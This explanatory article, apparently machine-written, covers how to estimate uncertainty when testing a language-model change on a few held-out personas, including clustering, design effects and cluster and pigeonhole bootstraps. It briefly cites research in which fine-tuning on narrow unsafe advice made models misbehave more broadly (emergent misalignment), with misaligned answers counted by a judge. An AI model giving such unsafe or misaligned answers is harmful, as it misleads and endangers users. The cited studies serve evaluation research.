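# Testing a learned effect on a few held-out personas: bootstrap intervals, statistical power and the claims they support

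## What a held-out check across personas measures

A held-out check across personas tests whether the effect of a change to a language model carries over to users or characters that were not used to produce the change. Developers may, for example, fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of some behaviour, or steer it, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it generates text. The resulting shift in behaviour is the *learned effect*. A *persona* is a description of a user or character, such as a retired nurse who distrusts hospitals. Evaluators write it into the prompt and collect many answers for each persona. The personas in one check form the *panel*.

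Evaluators run these checks because learned effects generalize unevenly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and counted unsafe answers on others. (Their "persona" is the model's own pattern of behaviour, not a user in the prompt, but the problem is the same.) When the training topic was extreme sports, unsafe medical answers rose with unsafe sports answers in all five models, but the slope, on a transformed scale of rates, was 0.16 in one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four. Evaluators could not have predicted this difference from the sports answers alone.

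Sometimes the transfer is nearly complete. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a steering direction to the choices Gemma-3-27B makes as its default assistant, with no persona in the prompt. They then steered with it under six personas, one of them "evil". Going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering raised the chance that the model picked the steered task by about 90 percentage points on average, and by at least 81 under every persona.

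A held-out persona is one that nobody used to produce, tune or select the change. If a developer tries ten steering strengths on a panel of personas and keeps the one that works best there, results on that panel will look better than they should, even though no persona in it contributed a training example. In practice the separation is often slightly incomplete. Gilg and colleagues used 50 pairs of tasks to choose the layer to steer and measured their main effect on 150 other pairs. They disclose that 38 of the 150 contain a task from the first set, and that they chose the range of strengths to display after looking at the larger evaluation. These problems hardly matter for an effect that runs from about 1% to about 99%, but they could account for most of an effect of a few points.

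It also matters what the evaluators hold out. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tests steering on 20 queries that were not used to extract the steering vector, and combines them with five pairs of system prompts to get 200 answers per trait. This checks steering on new questions, but a check on new personas has to withhold whole personas and everything collected under them. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) describes a similar split, by study rather than by persona, for a model fine-tuned to imitate human survey answers. The training set contained 170 of 210 studies, and the other 40 were held out in full.

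### Rows, persona effects and the panel mean

The smallest unit of the data is the *row*, which is the score of the changed model's answer minus the score of the baseline model's answer for one prompt under one persona. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) uses this kind of paired design and gives both versions the same inputs and generation settings.

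Pairing removes the variation that the two answers share, such as the effect of a prompt that is hard for any model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third if two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5.

The *persona effect* is the mean of the rows under one persona. The *panel mean* is the mean of the persona effects, and it equals the mean of all rows when every persona has the same number of rows.

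In an invented example, developers fine-tune a model to correct users' factual mistakes instead of going along with them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 100% for how clearly it makes the correction. The evaluators draw six personas at random from a large pool of written user descriptions, none of them used in training, tuning or selection. Under each persona, they run 50 prompts through both the original and the fine-tuned model. This gives G = 6 personas and m = 50 rows per persona, or 300 rows in total.

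| Persona (invented data) | A | B | C | D | E | F | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, percentage points | −6 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 34 | 12 |

Rows vary around their own persona's effect with a standard deviation of 45 points, called the *within-persona noise*, σ (sigma). This is much larger than the mean of 12 because single graded answers are noisy, so evaluators collect 300 of them.

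The usual measure of uncertainty in the estimate of 12 is its *standard error*, the typical distance the estimate would move if someone repeated the whole study with fresh draws. For n independent observations, it is their standard deviation divided by √n. The 300 pooled rows have a standard deviation of about 46.4 (slightly above 45, because pooling includes the differences between personas), and 46.4/√300 is about 2.7. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 6.7 to 17.3.

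The "95%" describes the procedure, not this one interval. *Coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which the procedure's interval contains the true value, and for a 95% procedure it should be 95%. If coverage is actually 80%, the intervals are too narrow, but no one can tell this from a single interval. *Power* is the probability that a planned test detects an effect of a stated size, where "detects" usually means that the 95% interval excludes zero. If 2.7 were the right standard error, this design would detect a true effect of 12 points about 99 times in 100.

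These results all depend on counting 300 independent observations. The interval from 6.7 to 17.3 will not hold as a statement about users in general.

### The six personas, or the users they stand for

The phrase "repeated the whole study with fresh draws" hides a choice. Fresh draws of what?

One option is to keep the same six personas and draw new prompts and new answers. The target is then the mean effect on these six, and this is the *fixed-panel question*. Persona F always belongs to the panel, so its large effect adds no uncertainty. Only the noise within personas can move the panel mean, whose variance is

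$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}$$

and the standard error in the example is 45/√300, or about 2.6. (This takes the rows to be independent within and across personas. If the same 50 prompts recur under all six, the prompts bring a dependence of their own.) The result is almost the same as the naive 2.7, which may be why the naive calculation feels so natural. It is close to the right answer to a question that the evaluators may not have meant to ask.

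The other option is to draw six new personas as well. The target is then the mean effect over the whole population of personas from which the six came: the *population question*. Call the standard deviation of true persona effects across that population the *between-persona spread*, τ (tau). The variance of the panel mean becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}$$

The number of prompts appears only in the second term. With 5,000 prompts per persona instead of 50, the evaluators would know the mean effect on A to F almost exactly, but the first term would be the same.

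If all six personas in the example had the same true effect, noise alone would give their measured effects a standard deviation of about 45/√50, or 6.4 points. The actual standard deviation is 14.1, so the personas very probably differ in how they respond to the change. τ therefore matters here, because another draw of six personas could give an estimate noticeably different from 12.

Either question can be the right one, depending on what the personas are for. The fixed-panel question is right if a company ships a game with exactly six characters, because only those six matter, but not if the six stand in for future users. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this kind of choice explicitly for other parts of an evaluation. It treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because the target is an average over all those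 "that might have been drawn". It treats the model and temperature setting as fixed, because evaluators usually choose a judge model deliberately and do not want to generalise to a population of models.

Even the fixed-panel question can be hard to answer. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had GPT-4.1 play repeated cooperation games under sixteen personas to test whether cooperation rose when a game was more likely to continue. Under one wording of the instructions, the difference in cooperation was +0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a deliberately conservative 95% interval from −0.171 to +0.330. With only six games per persona in each condition, the effect could not be estimated precisely even for those sixteen personas.

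### From words to faces to personas

Psychologists of language have already had this argument. In a typical experiment, participants respond to two kinds of word, and the researcher asks whether one kind is faster to read. Researchers treated participants as a sample and tested whether the result would hold for new people, but they did not test whether it would hold for new words. In 1973, Herbert H. Clark of Stanford University criticized this practice in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

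Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, summarise Clark's point that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that an analysis has to account for them. Researchers assume that a *fixed effect* stays constant from one experiment to the next. They treat the units behind a *random effect* as a random subset of a population, so another run of the same experiment would contain different units. The fallacy is to analyse the words as though they were fixed and then draw a conclusion about language. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace Clark's paper back to work by Coleman (1964) and add that words can hardly be anything but a sample, because there are too many possible words and sentences to list.

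Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect and found that, in extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation raised false alarms at ten times the intended rate or more. A test with a nominal 5% error rate would then raise a false alarm at least half the time. But in the same simulations, the corrected test that Clark had proposed was very conservative when words varied little. According to Barr and colleagues, the field's leading journal for a time expected authors to report that test, but never required their results to pass it.

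Barr and colleagues give an everyday version with cats. A pet-food maker compares two recipes over 28 days, one in the morning and one in the evening, and ends up with 56 measured meals from only seven cats. A standard test on the 56 meals gives p = 0.09, which might leave the maker somewhat hopeful about the recipe the cats ate more of. Some cats eat more of everything, and comparing each cat with itself corrects for that. But a cat may also prefer one recipe, and more meals from the same seven cats won't show how common that preference is among cats.

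Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, extended the argument to experiments in which participants react to photographs of people from two racial groups. The photographs are a sample of those the researchers might have used. Judd and colleagues observed that analyses seldom accounted for this sampling, despite decades of warnings, and that ignoring it produced substantial bias. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), distinguishes differences in people's average response from differences in how much their response changes between conditions. When everyone takes part in both conditions, differences in average response cancel out of the comparison, but differences in change remain.

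The same applies to personas. Subtracting the baseline score removes a persona's usual level from each row, but not its sensitivity to the fine-tuning. The variation in that sensitivity across personas is τ. Personas are pieces of text that somebody wrote, drawn from a population that nobody could list, so they are at least as much like Clark's words as like the participants in an experiment.

The same problem has already arisen with test questions in language-model research. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that takes 100 school mathematics problems and makes 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Its creators reported consistent drops in accuracy on the variants across 25 models. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of those models, treated the 100 underlying problems rather than the 5,000 variants as the random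 units, and found a statistically significant change in 8. Some of the other 12 may also have got worse, but 100 problems were too few to establish this for each model.

### Panels that somebody picked by hand

The population question requires a defined population of personas. In the invented example, this is the pool from which the evaluators drew their six descriptions. Many real panels have no such pool. Someone writes a sceptic, a teenager, an expert and a villain because they seem interesting or unlike one another, and it is then unclear what population the panel is a sample of.

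Hand-picking the personas invalidates this calculation. The term τ²/G needs the spread of effects in the population, but in a hand-picked panel the spread partly reflects the evaluator's choices. An evaluator who looks for contrast will overestimate τ, while one who writes six variations on a polite professional will underestimate it and get an interval that is too narrow. The choice of personas also shifts the mean. In the invented panel the mean is 12, but it would be 7.6 without persona F and 15.6 without persona A. A standard error describes variation from random sampling, and these personas weren't randomly sampled. More prompts or a better formula won't help, because the population is undefined.

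A fair objection is that this standard would also count against most of psychology, where participants are usually whoever was available. Judd and colleagues define the participants in a study as those "thought to be" a sample of the ones that might have taken part, and Miller asks readers to suppose that test questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Such assumptions are reasonable, but someone has to argue for them from the subject matter, and others can dispute the argument. It is easier to make for people who answered an advertisement than for six personas that one researcher chose for being different.

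Hand-picking can also make it unclear what the personas represent. Wells and Windschitl (1999) pointed out in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using too few examples of a category threatens a study's construct validity, meaning whether it tests what it claims to test. If the only hostile user in a panel is also young and asks about tax, an unusual effect under that persona could come from the hostility, the age or the topic.

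Two recent persona studies limit their main claims to the fixed panel of personas they tested. Gilg and colleagues selected their personas deliberately, computed error bars over individual responses under each one, and limited their claim to "the prompted personas we test". Nakajima came closer to having a population. A seeded program generated the sixteen persona sentences by crossing two age bands with three two-way traits (agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, risk-averse or risk-seeking), but it did not control for names and occupations. Even so, Nakajima preregistered only claims about those sixteen prompts and labelled anything about the wider generator exploratory. Evaluators who want to make claims about a wider population have to define it before they see any results, as a list or a generator that others can inspect, and then choose personas from it at random.

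## Deciding what counts as one independent cluster

The interval from 6.7 to 17.3 was calculated as if the 300 rows of the invented example were independent. But 50 of those rows come from persona F, and whatever makes F respond so strongly to the fine-tuning raises all 50. A group of observations that share a source of variation is a *cluster*. Treating the members of a cluster as independent is an old mistake. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, that the ecologist Hurlbert named it pseudoreplication.

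### What the rows have in common

Evaluators can find the clusters by listing everything that two or more rows share. For the invented example the list might look like this:

| Shared source | Rows that share it | Needed for a claim that goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona description | 50 | more personas |
| Prompt | 6, if every persona gets the same 50 prompts | more prompts |
| Template or generator that produced the descriptions | up to 300 | personas from other templates or generators |
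| Random seed for generating answers | all rows generated with that seed | answers under other seeds |
| Fine-tuning run | 300 | more runs |
| Judge (the grader that scores answers) | 300 | other judges |

Personas and prompts vary between rows, so their effects show up as spread. All rows share the same fine-tuning run and the same judge. If that judge overrates the fine-tuned model, every row's score is too high by a similar amount, and the error can't be detected from the spread.

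The evaluators then decide which of these sources their claim must generalise over. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to cluster should depend on the study's design, though economists often justify it by the correlation of outcomes within a group. Researchers should cluster if they sampled groups from a larger population and then sampled units within them, or if they assigned a treatment to whole groups. A persona check meant to support a claim about a population of users fits the sampling case, because evaluators draw personas and then collect rows under each. The persona is therefore the cluster, and the correlation between its rows only determines how much the clustering matters.

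A broader claim may require clustering at a higher level. Suppose someone wrote the pool from three templates and the six personas include two from each. The evaluators have six clusters if they only want to generalise to new personas from those templates, but three if they want to generalise to new templates. Didenko and colleagues make the same point about rankings of language models, where the models are the clusters, so a panel of 11 to 20 models is a small sample however many questions each model answers.

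When every persona is tested on the same prompts, the responses are grouped by prompt as well as by persona. Evaluators who also want to generalise to new prompts have to resample both prompts and personas.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Each row is the sum of three parts: the population mean effect, a deviation that belongs to its persona, and noise that belongs to the row alone. The deviations have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ². Averaging m rows under one persona divides the noise variance by m, but it leaves the deviation as it was, because all m rows contain the same one. Each measured persona effect therefore has variance τ² + σ²/m, and the mean of G independent persona effects has variance

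$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}{G}$$

This is the formula for the population question with its two terms combined. It is easy to use because the numerator is the variance of the measured persona effects. In the example, the six effects have a mean of 12, and their squared distances from it add up to 992. Dividing by five gives a sample variance of 198.4. The standard error is √(198.4/6), or about 5.75 points, more than twice the naive 2.7.

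Noise accounts for σ²/m = 2,025/50 = 40.5 of the 198.4. The remaining 157.9 is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 12.6 points. Two rows under the same persona have only the persona's deviation in common, so their covariance is τ². Dividing it by the total variance of a row gives their correlation, the *intraclass correlation*:

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{157.9}{157.9 + 2025} \approx 0.072$$

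A correlation of 0.07 looks negligible, but every row has it with 49 others. If all Gm rows were independent, the variance of their mean would be (τ² + σ²)/(Gm). The *design effect* is the actual variance divided by this one:

$$\frac{(\tau^2+\sigma^2/m)/G}{(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/(Gm)} = 1+(m-1)\rho \approx 4.5$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect for surveys that sampled people within neighbourhoods. With the design effect here, the 300 rows estimate the mean as precisely as about 66 independent rows would. Adding more prompts under the same six personas could never raise the equivalent number of independent rows above G/ρ, or about 83.

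Using 66 as the sample size in an ordinary formula gives the right standard error, but makes it look much more precisely estimated than it is. The 5.75 is based on a variance estimated from six numbers, and only five of them can vary freely once their mean is fixed. The estimate therefore has five *degrees of freedom*, not 65.

A variance estimated with only five degrees of freedom is very imprecise. If persona effects follow a roughly normal distribution, a 95% interval for the variance behind the 198.4 runs from about 77 to about 1,190. The 300 rows are equivalent to about 160 independent ones at the lower variance and about 16 at the higher. Statisticians allow for this imprecision by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, which is 2.00 for 65 degrees of freedom and 2.57 for five. The interval around 12 just excludes zero with a multiplier of 2.00 but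 includes it with 2.57.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data*, Anglin (2026) tested the two corrections separately. The simulated classifier was right about 90% of the time and was scored on roughly 30 texts from each of 20 people, with an intraclass correlation near 0.1. A standard 95% interval for proportions, computed with the effective sample size alone, contained the true value in 93.0% of simulated samples. Adding the correction for degrees of freedom raised this to 94.7%. The degrees-of-freedom correction is small with 20 people, where the t multiplier is only 2.09, but much larger with six personas.

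### How far a nominal count can mislead

In 2024, Miller introduced clustered standard errors, which social scientists already used, to language-model evaluations. They work as a "sliding scale" from counting a cluster as one observation, when its scores move together perfectly, to counting every score in full, when the scores are uncorrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and for one Anthropic model the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9.3, so the questions were equivalent to roughly 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the ratio was only 1.10.

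Clusters can form unintentionally. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had language models answer survey questions as panels of 500 simulated respondents. Each respondent was a prompt giving four demographic attributes, such as gender, age band, region and education. Many respondents matched on all four, so a panel of 500 contained only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and repeated answers to the same prompt were nearly identical.

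Doudkin compared two ways of asking the questions and calculated an interval for the difference in error, once by resampling respondents and once by resampling distinct prompts. Across 20 combinations of survey and model, resampling prompts gave wider intervals, by a median factor of 2.27. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 5, so 500 respondents are equivalent to about 97 independent ones. That is within the range of 57 to 120, as expected if repeated answers add almost no information.

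Clustering made the results less precise, but all 20 intervals excluded zero by either method because most of the differences were several percentage points or more. In the invented panel, where the effect is about twice its corrected standard error, clustering could easily change the conclusion.

Doudkin also had two models answer 500 times under a single fixed prompt and resampled the individual answers. The resulting intervals measure how much a model's answers vary for that prompt, and Doudkin does not offer them as evidence about other respondents. They can be very narrow and still measure that variation correctly.

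### The same questions, grouped four ways

Several groupings can look reasonable but lead to different conclusions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each of the nine pairs of adjacent models, Kotawala calculated how many questions it would take to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The pair was "unresolved" if the test had fewer questions than that. Treating all questions as independent left four of the nine pairs unresolved, and treating the 14 subjects as clusters left six.

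The required number of questions changed most for the models ranked fourth and fifth. Detecting their gap of 6.6 percentage points seemed to require only 432 questions. But one of the two models was much stronger in some subjects than in others, and the intraclass correlation of the differences was 0.036. With about 859 questions per subject, even this small correlation gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the required number to 13,621.

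Kotawala then tried other groupings:

| Grouping of the questions | Clusters | Unresolved pairs, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (all questions independent) | – | 4 |
| Random groups | 14 | 4 |
| Each subject split in half | 28 | 5 |
| Subjects | 14 | 6 |
| Quartiles of difficulty | 4 | 9 |

Choosing the grouping with the most cautious result, or averaging over the groupings, would be a mistake. The members of a random group have nothing particular in common, so random grouping should give the same verdict as no clustering, and it does. Splitting each subject in half doubles the number of clusters but wrongly treats the halves as independent, since the two halves of chemistry still share whatever makes a model good at chemistry. Treating two personas from one template as separate clusters would be the same error if the claim had to cover new templates.

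The difficulty quartiles have a different flaw. Kotawala formed them from the ten models' own average scores, so they group questions by outcome. The four difficulty levels also aren't a sample from a larger population of levels. The nine unresolved pairs are therefore weak evidence that the leaderboard is that uninformative.

This leaves the subjects, which should count as clusters if the ranking is meant to hold for academic subjects in general, but not if it is meant only for these 14. Kotawala presents the whole analysis as a sensitivity check and does not claim to have found the one correct grouping.

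### Personas that are nearly copies

Language models now write many of the personas that evaluators use, and the models tend to repeat themselves. *Synonymix* (2026) reports that generated life stories differed in their facts but were remarkably similar in style. Several mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor", and a method for drawing less likely stories did not remove such repeated details. Longer descriptions may not help either. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), adding attributes to personas moved them closer together in the models' embedding space, where distance represents difference in meaning.

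Near-copies inflate the cluster count. Suppose the evaluators in the invented example reword each of their six descriptions slightly and add the reworded copies to the panel. If every copy shows the same effect as its original, the mean is still 12, but the formula now has G = 12 and the standard error falls from 5.75 to 3.9. This gain in precision isn't real, because nobody drew any new personas. Putting each original and its copy in one cluster corrects the error by bringing the count back to six.

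Personas can behave similarly without being statistically dependent. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight language models 1,144 personas built from 26 attributes and found that very different personas often produced the same answers. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly widened the range of behaviour on a personality questionnaire. If evaluators draw personas at random from such a pool, each draw is still independent. The personas respond alike, so τ is small, and a narrow interval is correct for that pool. Applying the interval to human users would be an error because they differ more. Adding personas from the same generator would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

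Developers of persona collections use automatic checks for copies. *HACHIMI* (2026), a system that generates student personas, computes a 64-bit fingerprint of each text from its three-character sequences and counts pairs whose fingerprints differ in only a few bits. This finds copied sentences but can miss a thorough paraphrase. Comparing embeddings is better at catching paraphrases, but all texts from one generator may have similar embeddings. Someone has to read the closest pairs and judge whether one is a version of the other, preferably before seeing any persona effects.

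#### Why the Vendi score does not count clusters

It is tempting to skip this reading and use a single number for how many "really different" personas a panel contains. Friedman and Dieng proposed such a number in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The calculation starts from a table of similarities between all n items, in which each item has a similarity of 1 with itself. After division by n, the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

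$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the result runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when they are completely dissimilar. Friedman and Dieng call it an effective number, but it has little in common with the similarly named effective sample size of 66.

The Vendi score depends on the chosen measure of similarity. For six personas, the score is 3.9 if one embedding model gives every pair a similarity of 0.5 and 2.1 if another gives every pair 0.8, even though the personas and their responses to the fine-tuning are the same. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports this dependence in data from 73 websites, where a variant of the score was 12.0 when the researchers compared full pages and 16.3 when they compared only the tops of the pages.

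A Vendi score for persona descriptions also doesn't measure outcomes or sampling, because it is computed from the text alone, whereas the design effect depends on the correlation between rows. Two descriptions can differ in almost every word and lead to the same effect, or differ in one word and lead to very different effects. Twenty personas drawn at random from a population of similar personas are 20 independent clusters even if their score is 3. Six very different characters invented by one researcher may score close to 6 without being a random sample from any population.

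Choosing personas to raise such a measure can make the panel less representative. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) selected small sets of personas from a large pool and measured what share of the pool lay within a fixed distance of a selected persona. The share was 59% for a random set but 0.5% for the set chosen to be as spread out as possible, because that method picks outliers. Outliers were useful to Moon and colleagues, who wanted varied ideas, but an evaluator estimating an average effect across the pool needs the random set.

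A sharp drop in the diversity score after a change of generator is still a reason to read the personas for copies.

### Copies of training personas in the held-out panel

A near-copy is a bigger problem when its original was in the training data, because the fine-tuned model may have learned that particular persona, in which case the effect measured on the copy partly reflects memory. Anglin describes the same problem in classifiers of human text, which can learn a speaker's idiosyncrasies, and recommends putting all of a speaker's texts in either the training data or the test data. Anglin adds that this may be unnecessary if the classifier will only be used on people already in the data.

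If the pool contains near-copies, a random split by persona will put some in training and others in the held-out panel. Evaluators should group the near-copies first and then assign each whole group to one side.

This kind of leakage biases the estimate at any cluster level. A little of it may be harmless in a large test set. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, report that two of their test images also appeared in training with different statements attached, and they kept both among the 1,000 test items. But in a panel of six, one leaked persona is a sixth of the evidence. If persona F were a paraphrase of a training persona, the evaluators would have to drop it, and the estimate would fall from 12 to 7.6.

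### One training run

Fine-tuning is partly random, for instance in the order of the training examples, so a second run on the same data gives a somewhat different model. When all rows come from one run, that run's peculiarities affect the whole panel, and adding personas cannot show how much the results would change with another run.

Hoque and Hossain fine-tuned a model to pick the true statement about an image. In their original run, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples lowered the error rate by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.0 points. When they repeated the training with three new random seeds, the improvement disappeared, with average error rates of 3.97% and 4.03% for the two sizes. Because the original interval came from resampling only test items, it did not account for variation between training runs.

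How much runs vary depends on what the evaluators measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy differed by up to 7.7 percentage points between three runs of the same fine-tuning, more than any change to the data or recipe had produced. All three models nevertheless wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, as the training intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found little variation when its researchers repeated one setting with resampled training data, though they did this for one model under an earlier recipe. Other evaluators can't use either result to predict how much their own behaviour of interest will vary between runs.

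If the mean effect varies between runs with variance ω², this adds ω²/R to the variance of an average over R runs. With one run, the added variance is ω², and it cannot be estimated from the data. If ω were 5 points in the invented example, the standard error for a claim about the training method would be √(5.75² + 5²), about 7.6 points instead of 5.75. Adding more personas could not reduce it below 5 points.

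A developer testing how one fine-tuned model behaves before release can leave this term out, because users will only interact with that model. Anyone who claims that the training method produces the effect needs several training runs.

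## Computing a bootstrap interval or band over personas

The standard error of 5.75 points came from a formula for the mean. Evaluators often report other statistics, such as the median persona effect, the ratio of two rates, or the steering strength at which an effect peaks, and many of these have no convenient formula for the standard error. The *bootstrap* estimates it by simulation. It treats the personas in the panel as a stand-in for the population, draws new panels from them at random, and records how much the statistic varies between draws.

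The bootstrap adds little for a plain mean. Miller considers it unnecessary in simple cases, and simulations on the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed support this. With 200 test inputs and five model runs on each, an interval based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy in 94.7% of simulated studies, and a bootstrap interval did so in 95.2%. The two intervals had almost identical widths. Indeed still prefers the bootstrap as a default because the same procedure works for other statistics.

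### The cluster bootstrap, step by step

The *cluster bootstrap* redraws whole clusters, which here are personas:

1. Draw G personas at random from the panel, with replacement. Some will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the rows of each drawn persona, and keep the changed model's score paired with the baseline score for the same prompt.
3. Give every draw its own identifier, so that a persona drawn twice counts as two personas.
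4. Recompute the whole statistic on this new panel.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, for example 10,000. Each repetition is a *replicate*.
6. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. The range between them is the 95% *percentile interval*.

Suppose the first draw from the invented panel is B, F, C, F, A, D. Persona E is missing and F appears twice. The effects are 2, 34, 8, 34, −6 and 14, with a mean of 14.3. The new panel still has 300 rows, but 100 of them come from F.

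Step 3 prevents a common programming error. If the code averages the rows by persona name, it merges the two copies of F, leaving five personas with a mean of 10.4. The error is easy to miss because the code runs normally and the result looks plausible.

Pairing keeps differences in the personas' usual scores out of the comparison. Drawing one set of personas for the changed model and another for the baseline would bring those differences back. Indeed keeps pairs together when it compares step-by-step reasoning with direct answers. On 717 biology questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B by 4.7 percentage points, with an interval from 2.3 to 7.2.

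Step 4 includes repeating every choice that depended on the panel. For example, if the evaluators report the best of ten steering strengths, each replicate has to pick its own best strength. The recomputed statistic also has to match the claim. In one variant, Indeed replaced the five runs on each input with their most common answer before resampling. A majority of several runs is right more often than a single run, so the intervals were centred on the majority's accuracy and never contained the single-run accuracy they were meant to estimate.

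With six personas there are only 6⁶ = 46,656 possible ordered draws, so a computer can go through all of them. Their means have a standard deviation of 5.25 points, and the percentile interval runs from 2.0 to 22.7, compared with 6.7 to 17.3 for the naive interval. A typical draw contains only four different personas, and a third of the draws leave out F.

This interval excludes zero, whereas the one with the t multiplier of 2.57 includes it. The percentile interval is too narrow with so few personas.

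### Why the rows stay together

Redrawing the 300 rows individually would reproduce the naive standard error of 2.7, because it again treats the rows as independent. Nadaf (2026) gives this reason for always resampling clusters rather than rows in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which examines how fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. The clusters in that study are prompts rather than personas, and each includes a prompt's paraphrases and all the answers.

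One of Nadaf's fine-tuned models gave 400 answers to eight questions, and a judge model rated 21 of them, or 5.25%, as misaligned. Resampling the questions gives an interval of 0 to 15.25%, while treating the answers as independent would have given about 3% to 7%.

The interval's lower end is zero, so at least 1 in 40 bootstrap replicates contained no misaligned answers. With eight questions, this is plausible only if all 21 misaligned answers came from three or fewer questions.

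Nadaf discloses one departure from the rule. One set of measurements on removing the misbehaviour used the individual test item as the unit, although the 195 items came from only 75 prompts. This does not affect the estimates, but it makes their intervals too narrow.

### How many replicates

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, separates two errors in a bootstrap estimate of variance. Simulation noise comes from using a limited number of replicates, and adding more reduces it. Systematic error can remain even with unlimited replicates, because the resampling may not imitate the way the data arose.

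In the invented example, each end of the interval would typically be about 0.4 points off with 1,000 replicates and 0.1 to 0.2 points off with 10,000. Nadaf uses 10,000 for most results and 2,000 for a few. Since replicates take almost no computation for a simple statistic, 10,000 is a sensible default.

Enumerating all 46,656 draws removes simulation noise, but the interval is still based on six personas. Those draws contain only 462 different panels if we ignore order. A million random replicates would repeat those same panels and add no information about any other persona.

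### Redrawing rows within personas

After drawing a persona, some analysts add a second stage in which they redraw its 50 rows with replacement, because they worry that keeping the rows fixed leaves out the randomness of the model's answers.

But one-stage resampling already includes that randomness. Noise in the rows accounts for 40.5 of the measured effects' variance of 198.4, and redrawing the personas carries it into the replicates. A second stage then adds nearly the same amount again, so with many personas the variance comes out as roughly

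$$\frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/m}{G} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}{G}$$

In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs per input, two-stage intervals were 31% wider than one-stage intervals and contained the true value in 98.9% of studies instead of the intended 95%. Nearly all the variation was between runs on the same input (the intraclass correlation was about 0.025), which makes double counting especially harmful. The two methods' intervals converge as the correlation approaches 1.

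Drawing a single run for each input was even worse. It made the intervals more than twice as wide as the one-stage intervals, because they were intervals for an estimate from one run, while the actual estimate averaged five runs.

In the invented example, a second stage would raise the bootstrap standard error from 5.25 to about 5.9. This is close to the formula's 5.75 only because the double counting raises the figure by about as much as having only six personas lowers it. With five prompts per persona instead of 50, the two-stage figure would be about 11.5, when the correct one is 9.7.

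The right method for the fixed-panel question is to keep all six personas in every replicate and redraw only the rows within each. This gives the earlier standard error of about 2.6.

### When all personas answer the same prompts

If all six personas answered the same 50 prompts, the rows are also clustered by prompt. Redrawing only the personas cannot measure how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, because every replicate contains the same 50.

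Owen's *pigeonhole bootstrap* resamples both personas and prompts. The evaluators arrange the scores in a grid with a row for each persona and a column for each prompt. They independently draw six personas and 50 prompts, both with replacement, and keep the cells where the drawn rows and columns cross. If persona F is drawn twice and prompt 12 three times, their cell appears six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) uses the same procedure for participants and words, and adds that a combination missing from the original data stays missing in the resample.

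To see what this procedure estimates, let κ² be the variance of the prompts' own effects and σ_E² the noise that remains in each row once persona and prompt effects have been removed. Over new personas and new prompts, the variance of the panel mean is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{G}+\frac{\kappa^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{Gm}$$

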